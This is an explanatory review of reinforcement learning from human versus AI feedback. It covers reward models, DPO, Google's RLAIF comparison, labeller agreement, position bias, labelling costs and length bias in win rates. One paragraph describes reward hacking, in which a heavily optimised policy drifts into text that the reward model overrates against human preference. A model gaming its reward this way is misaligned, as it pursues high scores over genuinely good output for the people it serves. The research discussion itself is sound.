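# Can preference labels from an off-the-shelf language model replace human labels in reinforcement learning from feedback?

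## Reinforcement learning from human and AI feedback

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's judgements, called preference labels, of which of two answers to the same prompt is better. The method suits tasks in which people find it much easier to compare two answers than to write an ideal one (Liu, Shi and Sun, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, 2026). *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) calls it the dominant technique for correcting harmful or biased behaviour that a model learns from raw text. In reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF), which began with *Constitutional AI* (2022), a language model gives some or all of the labels instead.

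Human labels are slow and expensive to collect, so it matters whether a language model can replace them. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020) reports that a single summarisation dataset took thousands of hours of labellers' time, plus the hours researchers spent training and checking the labellers. *RLAIF vs. RLHF* (Lee, Phatale and colleagues, 2024), Google's direct comparison of the two methods, puts the cost of labelling a pair of summaries at 67 US cents for a human and 6 cents for a model, at 2023 prices. Later estimates show a wider gap. *Human or Synthetic?* (Banerjee, Mendes and colleagues, 2026) estimates $1.30 for a human preference example and one to two cents for a synthetic one, including writing the conversation. For the simpler job of marking comments as hate speech, *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* (2026) reports 8.3 cents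 per human label and 0.1 cent per label from GPT-5.2.

Labels are only part of the cost, however. Stiennon and colleagues also used about 320 GPU-days to train their largest model with reinforcement learning, and free labels would not have reduced that.

### From a Reddit post to a trained model

RLHF usually has three stages, which can be illustrated with a short Reddit post from the data of Stiennon and colleagues. A 20-year-old man writes that he is nervous about his first ever date and would like tips. The next day, he will cycle to the beach with a girl he met at a festival a few days ago. He had a girlfriend for three years, but they never went on dates. Like many Reddit users, he includes a one-line summary, known as a TL;DR ("too long; didn't read").

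The first stage is **supervised fine-tuning (SFT)**. Developers take a model that has learned to predict text in general and train it to imitate good examples of the task, in this case posts with their authors' own summaries. For the beach post, the resulting SFT model wrote that the author was going to the beach with a girl he had met a few days earlier, and asked what to bring and what to do (summary B). The man's own summary (summary A) mentions a first date after three years in a relationship, the beach and his terror, and asks the same questions. Imitation can produce a decent summary, but the training objective does not distinguish between inventing a fact and choosing a different synonym.

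Developers use preference labels to train the **reward model**. A labeller reads the post and both summaries and picks one. The choice here is not obvious, because Summary A conveys the man's nerves but could leave a reader thinking he has just come out of a long relationship full of dates, while Summary B is accurate but omits that this is his first date. If the labeller picks B, the developers train the reward model to score B above A, and they do the same for tens of thousands of other pairs. The reward model starts as a copy of the SFT model with an added output layer that gives a single number.

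The usual link between scores and choices is the Bradley-Terry model. It sets the probability that a labeller prefers response $y_w$ to response $y_l$, given prompt $x$, at

$$P(y_w \succ y_l \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}},$$

where $r$ is the reward model's score. Training minimises the average negative logarithm of the probability that this formula gives to the labels, with $y_w$ now standing for the response that the labeller chose:

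$$\mathcal{L}(r) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,\,y_w,\,y_l)}\Big[\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big)\Big].$$

If B scores 1.2 and A scores 0.4 (invented numbers), the difference is 0.8, so the predicted probability that a labeller picks B is σ(0.8), or 0.69, and the loss on this pair is −log 0.69 = 0.37. Had the labeller picked A, the same scores would have given a loss of 1.17, and training would have narrowed the gap between them and then reversed it. Adding ten points to both scores changes neither the probability nor the loss, because both depend only on the difference. Stiennon and colleagues therefore set the zero point by convention, at the average score of the human-written summaries.

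The formula assumes that one number per response is enough to predict every comparison. In *Similar Models, Broken Odds*, Bakshi, Bose and colleagues (2026) tested whether one number per chatbot is enough, using 1.8 million public votes. When voters compared two versions of the same model, the log-odds of their votes were 1.37 times what single scores implied. They suggest only as a hypothesis that reward models have the same problem, but reward-model data do mix pairs of very similar responses with pairs from quite different sources.

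**Reinforcement learning** is the last stage. The policy, the model being trained, starts as another copy of the SFT model. It writes a summary, the reward model scores it, and an algorithm adjusts the policy to make high-scoring summaries more likely. No labeller takes part in this stage, and in Stiennon and colleagues' experiments each policy wrote a million summaries, compared with about 65,000 labelled pairs. The policy therefore depends heavily on how well the reward model generalises from the labels.

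The policy does not simply maximise the score. The standard objective subtracts a penalty for moving away from the SFT model:

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{x,\; y \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x)}\big[r(x,y)\big] \;-\; \beta\, \mathbb{E}_{x}\Big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{SFT}}(\cdot \mid x)\big)\Big].$$

The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ is the average of $\log\big(\pi(y \mid x)/\pi_{\mathrm{SFT}}(y \mid x)\big)$ over the policy's responses, and β sets how much reward is subtracted per unit of divergence. Stiennon and colleagues used a β of 0.05, and their largest policy ended with a divergence of 14. A typical summary from that policy was therefore $e^{14}$, or about 1.2 million, times more likely under the policy than under the SFT model. Over a summary of forty tokens (words or pieces of words), this is a factor of only about 1.4 per token. The penalty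 was 0.05 × 14 = 0.7 points of reward.

The penalty prevents collapse, in which the policy gives nearly the same high-scoring answer every time, and reward hacking, in which the policy drifts into odd or poor text that the reward model overrates because its training data contained nothing similar. Stiennon and colleagues demonstrated reward hacking by training policies with penalties of different strengths and asking labellers to compare the resulting summaries with human-written ones. Light optimisation improved the summaries. With heavier optimisation, labellers liked them less and less, until the reward model's scores became negatively correlated with human preference.

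For the beach post, the finished policy wrote a longer summary that mentions the first ever date, the cycling, the nerves and the excitement, and ends by thanking the reader.

Direct preference optimization (DPO) gets from labels to policy without a separate reward model. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, start from the penalised objective above and note that its best policy is proportional to $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$, where the reference policy $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is normally the SFT model. Solving for the reward gives $\beta \log\big(\pi(y \mid x)/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\big)$ plus a term that depends only on the prompt. That term cancels when one response's reward is subtracted from the other's, and the Bradley-Terry loss becomes a loss on the policy itself:

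$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}}(\pi) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,\,y_w,\,y_l)}\left[\log \sigma\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}\right)\right].$$

In the example, training makes B more likely relative to A than it was under the SFT model. DPO needs the same preference labels as RLHF, so it raises the same question of who should provide them.

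### What changes when a model gives the labels

In its basic form, RLAIF differs from RLHF only in the source of the labels. Lee and colleagues give a language model instructions, a post and two summaries, ask it to choose "1" or "2", and record the probability it assigns to each answer. They then train the reward model on those probabilities.

Human and AI labels also differ in form. A human label records only which response was chosen, and under the Bradley-Terry loss it always pushes that response's score up relative to the other's, however far ahead it already is. An AI label can be a pair of probabilities, such as 0.6 for B and 0.4 for A. The loss is then lowest when B's score exceeds A's by log(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41, so the reward model can learn that B is only slightly preferred.

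Lee and colleagues use "off-the-shelf" to describe a model with general pre-training or instruction tuning (training to follow written instructions) but no fine-tuning for a specific downstream task. Such a model may still have learned from people. Read broadly, the term would include a commercial chatbot trained with RLHF, whose labels would pass on some of the human preferences in its own training. The labellers in Google's study were versions of its PaLM 2 model with instruction tuning but no reinforcement learning.

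People still do much of the work. They wrote the Reddit posts, the summaries for supervised fine-tuning and the users' side of the dialogues. People also judged the final policies in Google's study, with three raters for each of about 2,000 sets of responses. The rating instructions also came from people. Google's detailed prompt for summaries defines coherence, accuracy, coverage and overall quality in words that largely repeat OpenAI's instructions to its labellers. Stiennon and colleagues had developed those instructions by doing many comparisons themselves and discussing their disagreements with a small first group of labellers. A developer with a new task would still have to decide what makes an answer good before asking a model to judge answers.

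### The two main datasets

Most of the comparisons between human and AI labels use two public collections of human preferences.

Stiennon and colleagues built OpenAI's TL;DR dataset by filtering Reddit posts down to 123,169 with summaries of 24 to 48 tokens. About two thirds of the posts concern relationships. The labellers came from the freelancing platform Upwork and two labelling firms, Scale and Lionbridge, and were paid by the hour. Before reading a post, they wrote down what they understood from each summary. They then read the post and marked on a nine-point scale which summary was better and how sure they were. The instructions told them to consider, roughly in order of importance, whether a summary gives the essence of the post, is clear, is accurate, serves the same purpose as the post, is concise and keeps the post's style. Most pairs got one label from one person. On a subset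 that the researchers also judged, labellers agreed with them 77% of the time, compared with 50% expected from guessing.

In about 28,000 of the TL;DR pairs, one summary is the poster's own. Models wrote all the other summaries, and most of these models had about one billion parameters. More than 8,000 pairs compare two summaries from a policy already trained with reinforcement learning. Reported sizes of the dataset vary. Stiennon and colleagues give 64,832 comparisons and Lee and colleagues 92,000, while *Curiosity-Driven Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) lists 93,000 pairs for training and 86,000 for validation, some of them on news articles. The public release also includes OpenAI's evaluation data, which probably explains much of the difference.

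Anthropic's HH ("helpful and harmless") dataset comes from *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022). Crowdworkers from Amazon's Mechanical Turk and Upwork chatted with a model, saw two replies at each turn, and chose one to continue with. For the helpful half, they asked for assistance and chose the more helpful and honest reply. For the harmless half, they tried to provoke the model into bad behaviour and chose the more *harmful* reply, so the reply they rejected is the one labelled as preferred for harmlessness.

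Bai and colleagues mostly let the crowdworkers decide what "helpful" and "harmful" meant, and did not filter them by the quality of their labels. When they checked, their own researchers agreed with the crowdworkers on only about 63% of pairs. Nearly all the replies came from models with 52 billion parameters. Google used the base part of the dataset, which has 44,000 helpfulness pairs and 42,000 harmlessness pairs. Later rounds, with replies from improved models, added 74,000 helpfulness pairs and only 2,000 harmlessness pairs.

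### Three meanings of "replace"

The claim that AI labels can replace human ones may mean that the model picks the same response in a pair as a person did. Labeller agreement, the share of pairs on which the two labels match, measures this. The claim may also mean that a reward model trained on AI labels is as good as one trained on human labels. The usual test is reward model accuracy, the share of held-out human-labelled pairs in which the reward model gives the human-preferred response the higher score. Or it may mean that the final policies are equally good. This is measured by win rate, how often a judge prefers one policy's response to another's, and, for harmlessness, by the share of responses that raters call harmless.

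Success on one measure does not guarantee success on the next. Imagine two AI labellers that each agree with people on 75% of pairs, where one errs at random and the other errs by favouring the longer response. Random mistakes largely cancel out over many thousands of pairs, so the reward model can still learn roughly the human ranking. The bias towards length does not cancel out, so the reward model learns it, and reinforcement learning then produces a policy that pads its answers.

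Accuracy on held-out pairs can mislead in a similar way. Those pairs come from the same models as the training pairs, but reinforcement learning moves the policy towards responses that those models rarely generated. Two reward models with equal accuracy may score such responses very differently. A less accurate reward model may also do no harm if its errors are on pairs whose responses are almost equally good.

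AI labels also don't have to match the human ones for the final policy to please people. The recorded human label is usually one person's choice, and in HH, Anthropic's own researchers would have disagreed with that choice more than a third of the time. When a model's label differs from the human one, the model may be wrong or it may agree with most other people, but both cases count as errors under labeller agreement.

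## How closely a language model's labels match human labels

Labeller agreement is the easiest of the three measures to get, because it needs only a model and some pairs that people have already judged. Lee and colleagues measured it on summarisation, helpful dialogue and harmless dialogue, and used the results to choose the prompts for their training labels.

### From prompt to soft label

The prompt opens with a preamble that describes the task. Some versions then give worked examples, each with a post, two summaries and the right answer. The post and the two summaries that the model has to judge come next. The prompt ends with "Preferred Summary=", so the natural next token is "1" or "2".

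Lee and colleagues wrote two preambles for each task. In the "base" preamble for summaries, they tell the model that it is an expert rater and should output 1 or 2 to indicate the better summary. The "detailed" preamble adds criteria that largely repeat OpenAI's instructions. For harmless dialogue, they ask the model which reply is more *harmful*, the same question Anthropic's crowdworkers answered. An answer of "2" therefore counts as a preference for reply 1.

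The researchers do not wait for the model to write an answer. They take the log-probabilities $\ell_1$ and $\ell_2$ that it assigns to the tokens "1" and "2", ignore every other token, and rescale so that the two probabilities add up to one:

$$P(1) = \frac{e^{\ell_1}}{e^{\ell_1}+e^{\ell_2}}, \qquad P(2) = 1 - P(1).$$

Some prompts use chain-of-thought, which has the model reason before it chooses and takes two passes. In the first pass, the prompt ends with a request to explain which summary is better, and the model writes a short rationale. In the second, the researchers append the rationale and then "Preferred Summary=" to the original prompt, and read the two probabilities as before.

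They run the whole procedure twice for each pair, with the summaries in opposite orders, and average the results.

The beach post, with invented probabilities, shows why the order of the summaries matters. With summary A first, suppose the model gives "1" a probability of 0.54 and "2" a probability of 0.36, with the other 0.10 spread over other tokens. The log-probabilities are −0.62 and −1.02, which rescale to 0.60 for A and 0.40 for B. With B first, the model gives "1" a probability of 0.72 and "2" a probability of 0.18, which rescale to 0.80 for B and 0.20 for A. Averaging the two orders gives a soft label of (0.40 + 0.80)/2 = 0.60 for B and 0.40 for A. The model favored whichever summary came first, but it gave B a higher probability in first position (0.80) than it gave A (0.60), and the average reflects that difference.

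Lee and colleagues round the soft label to a choice, B in this example, before computing labeller agreement. A label of 0.51 counts the same as one of 0.99, so agreement doesn't measure how well the model's confidence reflects the difficulty of the pair.

### What changed agreement

The labeller was PaLM 2 L, the largest of the three PaLM 2 models that Google tried. The table gives its percentage agreement with human labels for seven of the prompts.

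| Prompt | Summaries | Helpful | Harmless |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 76.1 | 67.8 | 69.4 |
| Base, two examples | 75.7 | 66.8 | **72.1** |
| Base, reasoning | 77.5 | **69.1** | 70.6 |
| Detailed | 77.4 | 67.6 | 70.1 |
| Detailed, two examples | 76.3 | 67.3 | 71.6 |
| Detailed, reasoning | **78.0** | 67.8 | 70.1 |
| Detailed, reasoning, two examples | 76.8 | 67.4 | 69.2 |

The best prompts beat the plain one by 1.9 points on summaries, 1.3 on helpfulness and 2.7 on harmlessness (the text of Google's paper gives 1.7 for harmlessness, which does not match its table). Each task had 3,000 to 4,000 pairs, so an agreement rate near 75% has a standard error of about 0.7 points. Comparisons between prompts are a little more precise because they use the same pairs, but a gap of a few tenths of a point is too small to tell two prompts apart. The best figures are also slightly too high, because the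 researchers tried ten or so prompts and reported the best one's score on the same pairs they had used to pick it. Even small gains may matter, since in Google's one test of this, labels with 1.9 points more agreement led to a policy that raters preferred.

Detailed instructions improved agreement with human labels on summaries but made little difference on dialogue. Lee and colleagues suggest that judging a summary is more complex, so the model gains more from explicit criteria. Asking the model to reason before answering also helped on summaries with both basic and detailed instructions, but on dialogue it helped only with the basic ones. The model's reasoning is not always sound. In one example, it rejects a summary for stating that the poster's girlfriend has graduated from college, when the summary mentions her "lack of college graduation".

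Adding examples to the prompt helped only on harmlessness. On summaries, eight examples cut agreement from 77.4% to 69.8%, even though the prompts fitted within the model's context length. To check whether they had picked a bad example, the researchers repeated the one-example test ten times with a random example each time. The best run only matched the 76.1% that the model reached without an example. They suggest that the model already understood the task and the examples distracted it.

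Examples may have helped on harmlessness because the question is reversed, and an example shows which direction the answer should go. A recent experiment in *Parameter-Efficient Adaptation of LLM Judges to Human Annotation Policy* (Janusko, Kleinkop and colleagues, 2026) makes this plausible. Models rated an online shop's chatbot replies from 1 to 5, where 5 is the *least* toxic. The experiment measured their agreement with people by Krippendorff's alpha, on which 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. With a short rubric, the open model Llama 3.1 8B scored −0.54, partly because it used the scale in reverse. Reversing its ratings raised the score to 0.39. With the full guidelines that the human raters had used, the model scored 0.64. Those guidelines improved toxicity ratings for all four models in the experiment but had mixed effects on ratings of bias and personalisation, much as Google's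 detailed preamble helped on one task and not on others.

Self-consistency lowered agreement. This technique samples several rationales for the same pair and averages the resulting labels so that individual mistakes might cancel out. To get different rationales, the researchers had to raise the temperature, which controls how often the model departs from its most likely wording. With sixteen rationales, agreement on summaries fell from 78.0% to 76.2% at a temperature of 0.3 and to 72.8% at 1.0. Four rationales gave almost the same results. If the mistakes had been random, sixteen should have done better than four, so the sampled rationales were probably worse on average, as Lee and colleagues also suspect. In one rationale sampled at a temperature of 1.0, the model credits a summary with naming the parasite that infected some adopted kittens, when only the other summary names it.

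### Labeller size and position bias

Smaller models agreed with people less often. They were also more likely to pick the same position after the researchers swapped the two summaries, and so to change which summary they chose. These results are for summaries, with the detailed preamble and reasoning.

| Labeller | Agreement with human labels | Same position in both orders | Favoured position |
|---|---|---|---|
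| PaLM 2 L | 78.0% | 18% | First (94% of these cases) |
| PaLM 2 S | 73.8% | 21% | Second (91%) |
| PaLM 2 XS | 62.7% | 56% | Second (99%) |

Position bias could explain much of the gap between the largest and smallest models. If XS's averaged labels were no better than chance on the 56% of pairs where it chose the same position in both orders, they must have matched human labels on (0.627 − 0.56 × 0.5)/0.44, or 79%, of the other pairs to reach 62.7% overall. The same calculation gives 80% for S and 84% for L, so the gap between XS and L shrinks from 15 points to 5. These percentages are upper limits, because the averaged labels probably do better than chance. The pairs on which XS chose the same response in both orders were presumably also easier.

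Averaging over both orders removes the model's bias towards a position, but it cannot show which summary is better if the model never judged their content. The remaining errors are fairly harmless because the order of two summaries is unrelated to their content, which makes the errors close to random.

### Is 78% good?

Lee and colleagues consider 78% agreement good "in absolute terms" because Stiennon and colleagues estimated that human annotators agree with each other 73–77% of the time. The two figures cover different pairs, which weakens the comparison.

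In the study by Stiennon and colleagues, hired labellers agreed with OpenAI's researchers 77% of the time, and the researchers agreed with each other 73% of the time. Both figures come from pairs of summaries written by the same supervised model with 1.3 billion parameters. They exclude judgements of indifference but include hesitant ones. Across the whole training set, two labellers agreed 72% of the time.

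Google kept only the summarisation pairs on which the human labeller was confident, with a score of 1, 2, 8 or 9 on the nine-point scale. This seems to have removed most of the data. The researchers sampled 15% of the training pairs, about 13,800 if they drew from all 92,000, and ended up with 3,000 to 4,000. PaLM 2 L's 78% agreement with human labels therefore seems to apply to roughly the clearest quarter of the comparisons. The researchers did not filter the dialogue pairs by confidence.

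People also agree more on clear pairs. Stiennon and colleagues report that agreement between labellers and researchers ranged from about 65% for the least proficient labellers on the hardest comparisons to about 85% for the best labellers on the easiest. They also set a "high confidence" threshold for each labeller, above which they expected the labeller to agree with researchers 80% of the time. Google's fixed cutoff is a cruder version of that rule, so 80% is the nearest human equivalent to the model's 78%. On this evidence, PaLM 2 L was about as good as one more human labeller, or possibly slightly worse.

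A very good labeller could match a person's labels more often than another person would, because two people both make mistakes and the labeller would make few. Some disagreement would remain, as in an example from Stiennon and colleagues. A woman dreads shopping for a wedding dress because her mother left when she was 14, and she worries about crying in front of her future mother-in-law. Summary A describes her as doubting whether to try on dresses at all, which she never quite says. Summary B is accurate but mentions only the crying and the mother-in-law. Four labellers chose A and three chose B, so no single answer could match more than four of the seven labels.

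A simple model gives a rough ceiling. Assume that every pair has a consensus answer, the one most annotators would give, and that each annotator gives it with the same probability $p$ on every pair, independently of the others. Two annotators agree when both give the consensus answer or both miss it, so their agreement rate $a$ is

$$a = p^2 + (1-p)^2, \qquad \text{which gives} \qquad p = \frac{1+\sqrt{2a-1}}{2}.$$

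If two annotators agree 75% of the time, $p$ is 0.85, so a model that always gave the consensus answer would match a single recorded label about 85% of the time. The consensus answer can be wrong, for example when most people prefer a fluent summary without noticing that it is false.

The weakest assumption is that all pairs are equally hard. At the other extreme, annotators might be unanimous on half the pairs and split evenly on the rest. Two annotators would still agree 75% of the time, but a model that always gave the most popular answer would match only 75% of labels, because it could do no better than chance on the evenly split pairs. Real data fall between these cases. For each pair, let $p$ be the share of annotators who choose the more popular answer, and let $d = 2p - 1$, which runs from 0 for an even split to 1 for unanimity. Average agreement between annotators is then $(1+\mathbb{E}[d^2])/2$,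 and the ceiling on the model's agreement with human labels is $(1+\mathbb{E}[d])/2$. Since $\mathbb{E}[d^2] \le \mathbb{E}[d] \le \sqrt{\mathbb{E}[d^2]}$, annotator agreement of 75% puts the ceiling between 75% and 85%.

Stiennon and colleagues' data suggest that the truth is near the top of that range. On one set of pairs with several labels each, two labellers agreed 68.6% of the time, and a labeller agreed with the majority of a group of other labellers 74.4% of the time, with a standard error of 2 points. If all pairs were equally hard, the formula would give $p = 0.805$, and a labeller would match the majority of three others 74.4% of the time, or slightly more often with larger groups. If labellers were unanimous on some pairs and evenly split on the rest, the prediction would be 68.6%.

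If the nearest human figure for Google's confident pairs is 80%, the same formula gives a ceiling of about 89%, and PaLM 2 L's 78% match with the labels was 11 points below it. That gap overstates the model's errors, because many of the mismatches come from mistakes in the human labels. If the model's errors were independent of the humans', it would have given the consensus answer about 86% of the time, compared with 89% for a person.

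For dialogue, by contrast, PaLM 2 L matched the crowdworkers' labels 69.1% of the time on helpfulness and 72.1% on harmlessness, more often than Anthropic's own researchers did (63%). Applying the formula to 63% gives a ceiling of about 75%. But the formula assumes that the researchers and crowdworkers made independent errors around one consensus. They may have had different ideas of what is helpful or harmful, in which case the true ceiling is higher.

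### Later labellers

More recently, He, Qu and colleagues (2026, *Unifying Stable Optimization and Reference Regularization in RLHF*) tested nine open models and GPT-4 on the same three datasets, using 1,000 test pairs per task. They asked for judgements in two formats. In the "compare" format, the model sees both responses and picks one. In the "score" format, it rates each response alone from 1 to 10, and the higher-rated response counts as its choice. The table shows the percentage agreement with human labels for six of the models.

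| Labeller | Summaries: compare | Summaries: score | Helpful: compare | Helpful: score | Harmless: compare | Harmless: score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2 7B | 65.7 | 67.3 | 66.4 | 72.1 | 61.4 | 61.9 |
| Qwen2 72B | 71.4 | 75.0 | 71.2 | 73.3 | 67.2 | 73.9 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 68.5 | 74.8 | 67.4 | 72.4 | 68.9 | 74.4 |
| Mistral 8x7B | 67.8 | 75.9 | 68.6 | 72.4 | 51.2 | 72.1 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 72.8 | 79.3 | 68.1 | 74.3 | 60.3 | 81.6 |
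| GPT-4 | 72.9 | 76.1 | 73.7 | 73.8 | 55.6 | 79.1 |

When comparing summaries, GPT-4 and Llama 3.1 405B agreed with human labels 73% of the time, five points below PaLM 2 L. A likely reason is that He and colleagues used a random sample of test pairs, including the close ones that Google had filtered out. Their method also penalizes position bias more. They take one written answer for each order of the summaries and average the two agreement rates, so a pair counts as half right whenever the model picks the same position both times. Google averages the model's probabilities across the two orders before choosing a label, so it can still get a correct label from such a pair.

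Scoring gave higher agreement with human labels than comparing did, for every model on every task. This is probably partly because a model that is given one response at a time cannot favour a response for its position. Ties may also contribute to the difference. Two responses often get the same whole-number score, and He and colleagues do not explain how they counted those pairs. If they dropped them, the scoring figures cover only pairs in which the two responses got different scores.

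The labelling format mattered most for harmlessness. GPT-4 matched the human labels on 79% of pairs when it scored responses, but on only 56%, close to chance, when it compared them. Llama 3's safety training led to so many invalid answers that He and colleagues report no harmlessness figures for it. A developer cannot assume that a capable, safety-trained model will supply usable harmlessness labels, and needs some human labels to check.

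Larger models do not always agree with people more closely. Llama 3 70B matched human labels no better than Llama 3 8B when comparing summaries (58% against 61%), and in Janusko and colleagues' experiment, the 0.8-billion-parameter Qwen 3.5 beat the 9-billion-parameter version at rating personalisation with the short rubric. The researchers also trained the larger Qwen on about 9,600 human-rated replies, adjusting only a short learned prefix to the prompt. It then agreed with people more closely than two off-the-shelf models, GPT-5.4 mini and GPT-5.6 Terra, on bias, toxicity and personalisation. The human ratings evidently contained information about the raters' standards that the GPT models did not get from the short rubric.

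Current models reproduce people's overall preferences between summaries. In *Summarization is Not Dead Yet* (2026), five models and a crowd of human raters compared human-written summaries with model-written ones. Human summaries won 66–90% of the time according to the crowd and 70–95% according to the models. This is limited evidence about labelling, because reward models learn from individual labels, which can differ even when the totals match. If a crowd and a model each preferred the human summary in 80% of pairs, but their choices were otherwise unrelated, they would agree on only 68% of pairs.

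### What a label costs

Google's estimate of 6 cents per AI label uses GPT-4's 2023 prices, although PaLM 2 did the labelling. The average prompt had 830 tokens, at 3 cents per thousand, and the average rationale had 61 tokens, at 6 cents per thousand. That comes to 2.9 cents, which doubles because the model labels each pair twice, once with the summaries in each order. The estimate of 67 cents per human label assumes that an annotator reads 304 words, the average length of a post with its two summaries, at Google Cloud's rate of about 11 cents per 50 words. At these prices, labelling all 92,000 TL;DR pairs would cost about $5,500 with a model and $62,000 with people.

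Lee and colleagues acknowledge that they left out the cost of training annotators, the higher price of experts and the work of setting up the AI labeller. They also appear to have omitted the second pass of chain-of-thought, in which the model reads the prompt again along with its own rationale. Including it would raise the price of an AI label to about 11 cents. The human estimate covers only reading, but OpenAI's labellers also had to write. Taking the majority of three labellers would make human labels more reliable but triple their price. Doing so raised agreement with OpenAI's researchers from 72% to 77%.

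AI labels have become much cheaper since 2023, and Banerjee and colleagues estimate that they now cost one or two cents each. Neither estimate includes the human labels needed to check the AI ones. Google used 3,000 to 4,000 human-labelled pairs per task to choose its prompts and measure agreement. At 67 cents each, those pairs would cost $2,000 to $2,700 for every new task.

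## Google's comparison on summarisation and helpful dialogue

Cheap labels from a language model are only worth having if people like the resulting policy as much as one trained on human labels. Lee and colleagues tested this by training policies that differed, as far as possible, only in the source of their labels, then asking people to rank their outputs.

### How the test worked

Every policy and reward model was a version of the small PaLM 2 XS, and the main labeller was PaLM 2 L. For summarisation, the baseline was an SFT model that the researchers trained for one pass through Reddit posts and the posters' own summaries. For dialogue, they used an instruction-tuned PaLM 2 XS without this extra training. Because the baselines differ so much, a higher win rate on summaries would not show that reinforcement learning helped more there.

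For the RLHF policies, the researchers trained the reward model on the human labels that came with the TL;DR and HH datasets. For the RLAIF policies, they had PaLM 2 L judge the same pairs of responses instead. On each task, they used the prompt whose labels had agreed most closely with human judgments, and both prompts asked the model to reason before choosing. Because the pairs were the same, neither reward model was trained on better or more varied responses.

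The reinforcement learning algorithm was REINFORCE with a value function, a simpler method than the one OpenAI had used for its summaries. A second network, the value function, predicts the reward model's score from the prompt and the text so far. The loss for one response is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{PG}} = -\sum_t \log \pi(a_t \mid x_t)\,\big(Z - V(x_t)\big),$$

where $a_t$ is the token at step $t$, $x_t$ is the prompt plus everything written before it, $Z$ is the final reward and $V$ is the prediction. Suppose a summary scores 1.2 when the value function predicted 0.8 throughout. Training then makes each of its tokens more likely, with a strength proportional to 0.4. A summary that scores 0.5 becomes less likely, with a strength of 0.3. Without the prediction, both summaries would become more likely because both scores are positive, and the policy would need many more samples to learn which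 was better. The researchers added the usual KL penalty, with the same β of 0.05 for both kinds of label.

Three raters saw each post or conversation with three responses, such as one each from the SFT, RLHF and RLAIF policies, and ranked the responses by quality. The win rates come from these rankings. Lee and colleagues measured the raters' agreement with Kendall's W, which is 1 when everyone gives the same ranking, and got values of 0.6 to 0.7. This is less agreement than it may sound, because three people ranking at random would average about 0.33. The values correspond to an average correlation of 0.4 to 0.55 between two raters' rankings.

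### The results

The length-corrected figures in the table estimate what the win rates would have been if both policies' responses had been equally long.

| Comparison | Summaries | Summaries, length-corrected | Helpful dialogue | Helpful dialogue, length-corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RLAIF against SFT | 71% | 59% | 63% | 61% |
| RLHF against SFT | 73% | 61% | 64% | 61% |
| RLAIF against RLHF | 50% | 47% | 52% | 50% |

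Both methods clearly beat the SFT model, and raters had no significant preference between them. These direct and indirect comparisons are consistent. If the Bradley-Terry formula held exactly, policies that beat the SFT model 71% and 73% of the time would win about 47.5% and 52.5% of comparisons against each other, which is close to the even split the researchers observed.

Lee and colleagues report that the two policies' summaries were often similar. The tie in win rates alone does not show this, since one policy could have been better on half the posts and worse on the other half. One of their examples suggests that both policies had learned to include more detail than the SFT model. A teenager has bought a friend's old computer for 5,000 kroner and a monitor for about 2,000, and his angry mother has ordered him to return the computer. The SFT model wrote only that he bought a gaming PC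 without telling his mother, who is mad and wants him to return it. The RLHF summary adds both prices, the mother's 2,000-kroner limit and the question of who is right. The RLAIF summary adds that some of the money came from a shared family card and that the mother worries about being ripped off. It also gives the price of the computer as 7,000 kroner, which is the total with the monitor.

The two newer summaries are more informative than the SFT model's, but they are also two to three times as long.

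### How much of the gain was length

On average, the summaries that raters saw had 164 characters from the RLAIF policy, 161 from the RLHF policy and 132 from the SFT model. To estimate how much this mattered, Lee and colleagues fitted a logistic regression to the raters' choices for each pair of policies:

$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \sigma\!\left(a + b\,\frac{L_A}{L_B}\right),$$

where $L_A$ and $L_B$ are the lengths of the two responses in characters. The constant $b$ measures how much raters favoured a response for being longer, and $a$ captures everything else. Setting the ratio to 1 gives the length-corrected win rate, $\sigma(a+b)$.

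We can roughly estimate $b$ from the published figures. RLAIF summaries were about 1.24 times as long as the SFT model's, and correcting for length lowered the log-odds of a win from 0.90 to 0.36. That implies a $b$ of about 0.54/0.24, or 2.2. At that value, a summary 10% longer than an otherwise equal one would win about 55% of the time.

On summaries, the correction removed more than half of both methods' advantage over the SFT model. RLAIF's win rate against that model fell from 71% to 59%, and RLHF's from 73% to 61%, where 50% would be an even split. On helpful dialogue, both win rates fell by only two or three points. The comparison between the two methods changed little on either task.

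Part of the fall from 50% to 47% on summaries, which suggests a small advantage for RLHF, may come from the formula. The RLAIF summaries were 2% longer on average, which at a $b$ of 2.2 should lower the figure by about one point. But a plain ratio is biased against policy A, which was RLAIF in Google's head-to-head figures. If policy A writes 160 characters to B's 120 on one post, and 120 to B's 160 on the next, the ratios are 1.33 and 0.75. Their average is 1.04, so the regression adjusts A's result down as if A had written more, although both wrote the same amount. Stiennon and colleagues, whose method Google adapted, used the logarithm of the ratio, which averages to zero in this case.

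The corrected figures are also noisy. Two of the comparisons with the SFT model appear again in the paper's other experiments, apparently with the same policies but different rating sessions. RLHF won 74% of the time in the repeat, or 67% after correction, compared with 73% and 61% in the main test. RLAIF won 67%, or 63% after correction, compared with 71% and 59%. The corrected figures differed by six points for RLHF and four for RLAIF, more than any gap between the two methods in the table.

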